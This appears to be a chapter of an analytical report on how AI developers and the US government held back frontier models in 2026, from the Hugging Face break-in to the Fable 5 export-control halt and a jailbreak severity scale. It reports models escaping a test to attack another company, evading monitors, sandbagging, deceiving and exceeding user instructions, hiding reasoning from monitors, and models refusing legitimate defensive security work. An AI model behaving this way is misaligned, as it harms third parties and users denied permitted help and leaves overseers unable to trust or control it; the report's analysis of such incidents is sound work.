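In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each changed a release because of a possible biological danger, without visibly delaying it. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, released that May, would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it added filters and stronger protection against theft of the model.

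Anthropic meant the filters only to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that unlock nearly any forbidden answer. It did not aim to block a trick that works on only a few questions, or to hide a single widely available fact such as the chemical formula for sarin. This limit was reasonable because somebody building a weapon needs many correct answers in a row.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser. It treated the product as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that a beginner could use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI had set out its planned safeguards in June, while its models were still approaching the High threshold. Preparing early probably helped it launch the product without a long wait.

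### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. The company also worried that somebody might steal the model. Gizmodo quotes Anthropic's later explanation that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". From early April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

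Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's claim about the danger. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. An attacker needs both abilities, so the review supports Anthropic's caution but does not show how much more damage a public release would have done.

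The figure of seven months also suggests how long the restriction could have been useful. If other developers kept to the trend, they would have comparable models by about November whatever Anthropic did. But Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Dianne Penn, who managed product for Anthropic's research, called the release "deliberately more conservative". Organisations in Project Glasswing therefore had a head start of about two months, although Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 later in June after a demonstration against it reached the US government.

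The test results very probably caused the restriction in April. Anthropic makes money by selling access to its models, so it would normally have put its best one on sale. Outsiders cannot rule out other motives, such as a shortage of computing power, but the company suddenly moved engineers to security work, which suggests that it took the danger seriously.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking exercise and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The test ran without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, which OpenAI believes would have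 prevented the attack.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It then allowed smaller runs under stricter rules and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also extended monitoring from only the internal work it considered riskiest to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

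Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company then paused some training, outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. Pausing tests made sense for a few weeks after testing had caused harm, but a longer pause would have left the company knowing less about its next models.

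### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in when it tested GPT-6 Astra, a new model that had not been involved. On 6 August, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity, the company's highest level. It announced this the next day, slowed Astra's development and told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

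By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence and had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the tests became more demanding. Astra first got a perfect score on exercises in exploiting known software flaws. Its training data might have contained the answers, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. While attempting these, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

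Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the computer. Because the software was real, these results are much better evidence than a high score on an exercise, but they don't show how Astra would perform against a defended network.

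OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Organisations in an access programme got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, could use Astra's strongest hacking functions. OpenAI planned to let more defenders use them later.

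Everyone else got a model that refused more requests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also uses separate filters and looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations.

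However, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that these results came largely from tests that had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. The judgement was defensible, but it depended on behaviour tests that might not cover every situation, as Anthropic had discovered that summer.

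### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users asked for without checking with them.

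OpenAI could not solve this by restricting access, as it had for Astra's hacking functions, because the model would mislead trustworthy users too. It had to retrain the model or drop it.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a test changing a decision. OpenAI had set a launch month for GPT-6.1, but cancelled the release after bad test results. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it, so it doesn't look like a publicity exercise, although companies do sometimes leak news on purpose. OpenAI may have found it easier to give up GPT-6.1 because a successor was on the way. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. AP (2026) described the September decision as a delay, which is accurate for customers waiting for a better model, but GPT-6.1 itself was cancelled.

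Outside experts could say little about how dangerous GPT-6.1 was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to withholding a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. That warning matters more when a replacement arrives within weeks, because developers have had little time to check whether an improvement holds outside the tests.

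### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that his company had recently paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved monitoring.

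News reports often confused this release pause with a separate delay in training. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said he would push back the January date if safety work was going badly, but Anthropic has given no date for ending the release pause, which lasts until the filters improve. Existing models stayed on sale (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, had come out on 9 November. Unless the pause had delayed those launches too, it was at most three weeks old when Amodei disclosed it.

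The filters failed the test, not the models. Anthropic therefore has a clearer condition for ending the pause than OpenAI had with GPT-6.1, because engineers can measure how many dangerous requests a filter misses. But Anthropic both sets the standard and runs the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have released the same models a year earlier.

### How far the incidents explain the restraint

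The restriction on Mythos Preview came about three months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have caused it. A capability test was enough to change that release. The delay to GPT-6 Astra has a less certain cause. According to Forlini, an OpenAI spokesperson said the release was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company had then spent longer making it safe. The two-week pause in training would probably have delayed Astra whatever the hacking tests showed. The tests then meant that Astra also needed the stronger safeguards OpenAI's framework requires for a Critical model.

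A real incident can also make a later test more persuasive. In the earlier invented example, an official deploys unless the chance of unacceptable harm exceeds 10%, and an alarming test triples the odds of danger. If the official starts at 1%, the test raises the estimate only to 3%, and the official deploys. But if a break-in has already raised the estimate from 1% to 5%, which is still too low to stop deployment, the same test raises it to 14%, and the official does not deploy.

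OpenAI also changed its tests because of the break-in. It took the hardest tasks from the exercise that had gone wrong and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol before this test existed. In August it began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so GPT-6.1 probably faced a higher standard than its predecessors. The break-in may therefore have contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 in September, even though that model was not involved in the break-in.

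Models were also improving quickly during these months, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the speed of progress since the summer as the first of two reasons for slowing down. The US government was working out how to evaluate models before release, which gave companies a reason to show that they could restrain themselves. These changes make the rise in restraint after July only weak evidence that the incidents caused it. OpenAI's own explanations are stronger evidence, because they describe specific changes that followed from the break-in. Amodei denied that any incident, or credible fear of one, caused Anthropic's training delay.

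When a bomber carrying SRAM-A missiles burned at Grand Forks in 1980, the Air Force changed its procedures but kept the missile on alert. The fire did not reach the weapons, and the public remained unaware of the danger. In OpenAI's case, an outside victim, Hugging Face, could describe what had happened, which made it much harder for OpenAI to treat the problem as hypothetical.

### Caution or marketing

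Some critics think the companies use warnings as advertising, because a developer that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how capable it is. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has built a story about safety that strengthens its market position.

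The market reaction in November gave these critics some support. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Investors may have liked the company's caution, decided that the delay was too short to matter, or reacted to something else, and one day's trading cannot show which.

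Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. In his November essay, he replies that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He is open about wanting restraint to bring some commercial advantage. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. If this works, a company can benefit from being careful and still make its models safer.

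A company's sacrifices are a better guide than its motives, because a company that only wanted publicity would choose measures that required it to give up little. OpenAI's monitoring uses computing power that it could otherwise sell or use for research. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others in November. These sacrifices are real, but they do not show that the companies have given up enough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

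### What a few weeks can achieve

| Decision | Main finding | Time held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Fluent text on demand | 9 months | The full model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Leap in hacking ability | About 2 months | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | About 4 weeks from the warning | Astra, with its strongest hacking functions restricted |
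| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception, exceeding instructions | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 7 weeks later |
| Anthropic's new models, November 2026 | Misuse filters too weak | No end date | No new release by early December |

Except for GPT-2, every model in the table that eventually reached the public, either itself or as a close relative, did so within about two months. Companies have a reason to keep delays short. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. In the pseudonymous essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use when its models reach the limit of what it can control. However, the table also shows that a pause may not set a developer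 back much. OpenAI was still near the front after cancelling GPT-6.1. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world, behind Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Delaying one stage of development can also postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone them by a median of two or three days. Research continues during the wait, and Anthropic can use the results when training starts. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Amodei agrees that smaller research projects will make up some of the lost time, but says "far from all" of it.

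Lifland estimates that a different measure would achieve more than the training delay. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. By his estimate, continuing this practice would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The effects would add up because the wait would apply to each new generation, whereas the training delay happens once. These figures come from forecasting models with wide uncertainty, and nobody can check them yet.

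Short release delays are more useful when developers know what to do with the time. Between August and September, OpenAI had specific tasks to finish, such as isolating its test systems and making Astra refuse more requests. A company could wait six weeks and make no progress on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Delaying a release can also do harm, because defenders need capable models too. Safeguards meant to stop attackers sometimes block defenders as well. When Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help responding to the break-in, they refused because the work looked like hacking, and Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate security work in the same way. Withholding a model from everyone would leave all defenders without its help.

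*Beware delaying public deployment* raises another concern about companies that keep much stronger models for themselves. If they later release one, the public could face a large jump in capability, with less chance to adapt than if each step had been released separately. The essay also considers the opposite case, in which developers give defenders access first and keep the public version well behind, roughly as Anthropic did in April. This would work only if companies kept doing it for years, while losing sales to any rival that did not.

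### Models that may never be released

By late November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought that delaying releases was no longer enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many staff no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could ever be released safely. Some wanted to keep these models inside the companies permanently, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

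These sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the monitors. If that is right, tests would become less likely to reveal a problem as models became more dangerous, because the models could conceal the behaviour testers were looking for. Two dozen anonymous accounts cannot show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the sources work close to systems that outsiders cannot examine. The models were certainly powerful, since an unreleased version of Claude had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to do for more than 150 years.

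OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. It also said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which counts against relying on release decisions at all. Withholding a model stops criminals from buying access to it, but employees can still use it to build a more capable successor, and the model itself can still break into another company's systems during a test, as an unreleased OpenAI model helped to do in July.

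## The 2026 demonstration that led the US government to halt an AI model

In 2026, AI companies themselves made most of the decisions to hold back models, but in June the US government stepped in. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it. Researchers at Amazon had just found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

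### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic had started with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known the launch date and not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

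Amazon's researchers got past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the finding then reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Jassy told Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

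On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source said the company got this call at 1 p.m. and had 90 minutes to comply, but an official said the two sides had already been talking for hours. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

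### Whether the response fitted the evidence

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the government's account the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. The government then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and officials would not have acted if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

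Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. It also complained that the government had given it only spoken evidence. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic later needed about two weeks to build and check a fix, so it could not have finished one in 90 minutes. In practice, it could either withdraw the models that Friday or wait for the order, and it thought the evidence too weak to justify withdrawing them.

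Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Moussouris has helped to write international standards for reporting software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour in the report was ordinary defensive work and that suppressing it would make the model less useful to defenders. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine.

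Moussouris's opinion carries more weight than the petition, because the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she appears to have been the only outside expert to see it. Anthropic's later tests support her opinion. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including some of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Anthropic had much to gain from this result, but other researchers with access to Amazon's report could check it fairly easily.

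The government's best argument rested on how dangerous the model could be without its safeguards, not on the particular flaws. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and an outsider had got past some of those safeguards within two days of the launch. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. A failed safeguard matters more when the model can do more damage. If the bypass could also have unlocked Fable 5's strongest abilities, comparing the few flaws found with what weaker models could do would have missed the danger.

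Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, leaving what it calls a safety margin. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a filter scores each request for danger from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 30, while all harmful requests score above 60. A trick that lowers any score by 20 points would get a harmless request scoring 45 past the filter, because it would now score 25. Harmful requests would still score above 40 and be blocked, so the trick would bypass the filter only for harmless requests.

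Anthropic placed Amazon's finding in this category. To check that, officials would have needed to know how far into the blocked range the technique could reach. More testing could have shown this, but one afternoon was unlikely to be enough.

### How much the demonstration mattered

Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order. Officials had also learned that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of 111 they had approved for access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic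 intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had gained access. Semafor, which published the story, could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

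Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that the law did not require them to.

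The demonstration still very probably triggered the order. The government had let the launch go ahead, then demanded a withdrawal the day after Jassy's call. It asked Anthropic to fix the bypass Amazon had found and lifted the controls after Anthropic had done so. Without Amazon's report, the NSA might still have won some limits on foreign access to Mythos 5, but it is hard to see why officials would have given Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 off the market. The earlier disputes probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances.

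Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had the power to do this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write the export laws with AI systems that people use over the internet in mind. Anthropic complied, so no court had to decide whether the government had this power.

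### What ended the halt

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without a deal. According to press reports, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can currently build these, so insisting on them would have meant keeping every advanced model off the market.

The two sides settled for a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported and passes the blocked requests to an older model. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day. Fable 5 had been offline for nearly nineteen days, about five times as long as it had been on sale.

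The new filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right about the original finding, the halt deprived users of some useful help while adding very little safety, because an attacker could get the same results from a weaker model. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". Kessler referred Congress to CAISI for the government's own assessments. CAISI may have formed its opinion of the old safeguards after the order, but that opinion still makes the order harder to defend.

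Anthropic made broader promises at the same time. It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and lend staff to help test them. It will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and let them test the fixes. It also promised computing power for government research and support for a voluntary industry standard. These promises may prove more useful than the filter because they apply to future models.

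### A scale for rating jailbreaks

In June nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) was, so Anthropic could call Amazon's finding minor while officials called it a threat to national security. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic calls it Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

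| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | One flaw only | Many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns it into an attack | Many attempts by a skilled user | Works almost at once |
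| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn it | Months of specialist work, kept secret | Already public |

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if the jailbreak revealed an unknown flaw in very widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

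Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of software. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find Log4Shell, the rating is CJS-0, because every standard security scanner already detects the flaw and the jailbreak adds no capability. The same jailbreak would have rated much higher in December 2021, when (Anthropic assumes) no other tool could find the flaw. The rating changes because marginal risk is judged against the tools available at the time.

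By this standard, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. Sceptics may object that a company whose product the government had just halted wrote a scale on which the halt looks unjustified, though the involvement of Amazon, which made the original report, partly answers this. A more serious problem is that the scores depend on what a jailbreak has been shown to do. At first, officials may know only that a safeguard has failed, and the draft includes no guidance on what to assume until somebody has tested how far the failure goes. It also sets no level at which a government should halt a model.

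### Why officials moved so fast

Sandia's engineers spent about fifteen years trying to get their evidence about the SRAM-A missile to a cabinet secretary who would act on it. Amazon's finding reached the treasury secretary in a day, and the government acted the next day. Sandia's evidence was much stronger, but Jassy could speak directly to the White House, and the officials he reached had the power to act. Those officials were also ordering a private company to give something up, while the Air Force would have had to take its own missile off alert.

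Jassy was also unusually credible. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the government took the warning seriously. Although Amazon also develops its own AI models, officials had less reason to suspect it of exaggerating than they would a campaigner or a direct rival.

In the earlier invented example, an alarming test raised an official's estimate of the danger from 5% to 14%, enough to stop deployment. If the official distrusted the experts, the same test raised the estimate to only about 7%, too low to stop deployment. The decision can therefore depend on whether officials trust the experts presenting the evidence.

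But trusting the messenger only gives the official reason to believe the report is honest. If researchers could produce the same result with almost any model, the result is equally likely whether the model is safe or dangerous, and the official should stay at 5% however reliable the messenger is. Officials needed to know whether Amazon's result was of this kind, but they had no agreed test, so they could easily mistake an honest report of a minor problem for strong evidence of a major one.

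This case shows that a demonstration can persuade officials to act quickly even when the experts who examine it think it is weak, if someone the officials trust brings it to them and nobody has agreed how to judge it. One case cannot show how often this happens. An official may still be right to act before the evidence is clear, because a short halt is much easier to reverse than a serious cyberattack. That argument is stronger for a two-day halt, while testers determine the extent of a bypass, than for one of nearly three weeks.

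A hasty halt can also make later warnings less likely. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government (Nolan). Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched".

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The government next intervened in late June, this time before a launch. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to initially offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The offices cited security concerns, but no public account mentions a demonstration like Amazon's.

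OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June about 20 companies got access. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not under limits this strict, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and legally it was, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models.

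The limits lasted less than two weeks. After further testing and talks, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July (Holmberg (2026), *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). A White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need permission (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). If so, nobody in government had formally taken responsibility for judging the model safe enough to release.

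The review also covered only part of the risk. Later in July, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, with the public safeguards switched off. Limiting who could buy the model would not have prevented the break-in.

### Testing before release

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made testing agreements with the government in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a more formal system. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to be covered. Their developers may then give the government access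 for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that developers can decline to take part. However, Kessler had told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the order. The halt of Fable 5 meant that developers would have to take this warning seriously, which gave the voluntary system some force that the order itself lacked.

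Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, which developers run on their own computers, and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities a model must have to be covered (*Scoop*, 2026). Leaving out open models is a serious gap because their developers cannot withdraw them after release in the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

Unless the government publishes how it judges test results, outsiders will find it as hard as they did in June to tell whether a halt is justified. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged Trump that September to publish the framework. The government could publish its criteria without revealing the exact tasks, which testers may have good reason to hide because developers could train their models to pass them.

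The early access period might not have prevented the Fable 5 dispute either. Government testers had already helped attack the model's safeguards before the launch, and Amazon's report still caught officials unprepared. Another month might have revealed the bypass sooner, but the two sides would still have needed to agree on how much it mattered.

On 29 September, six companies signed a separate accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".
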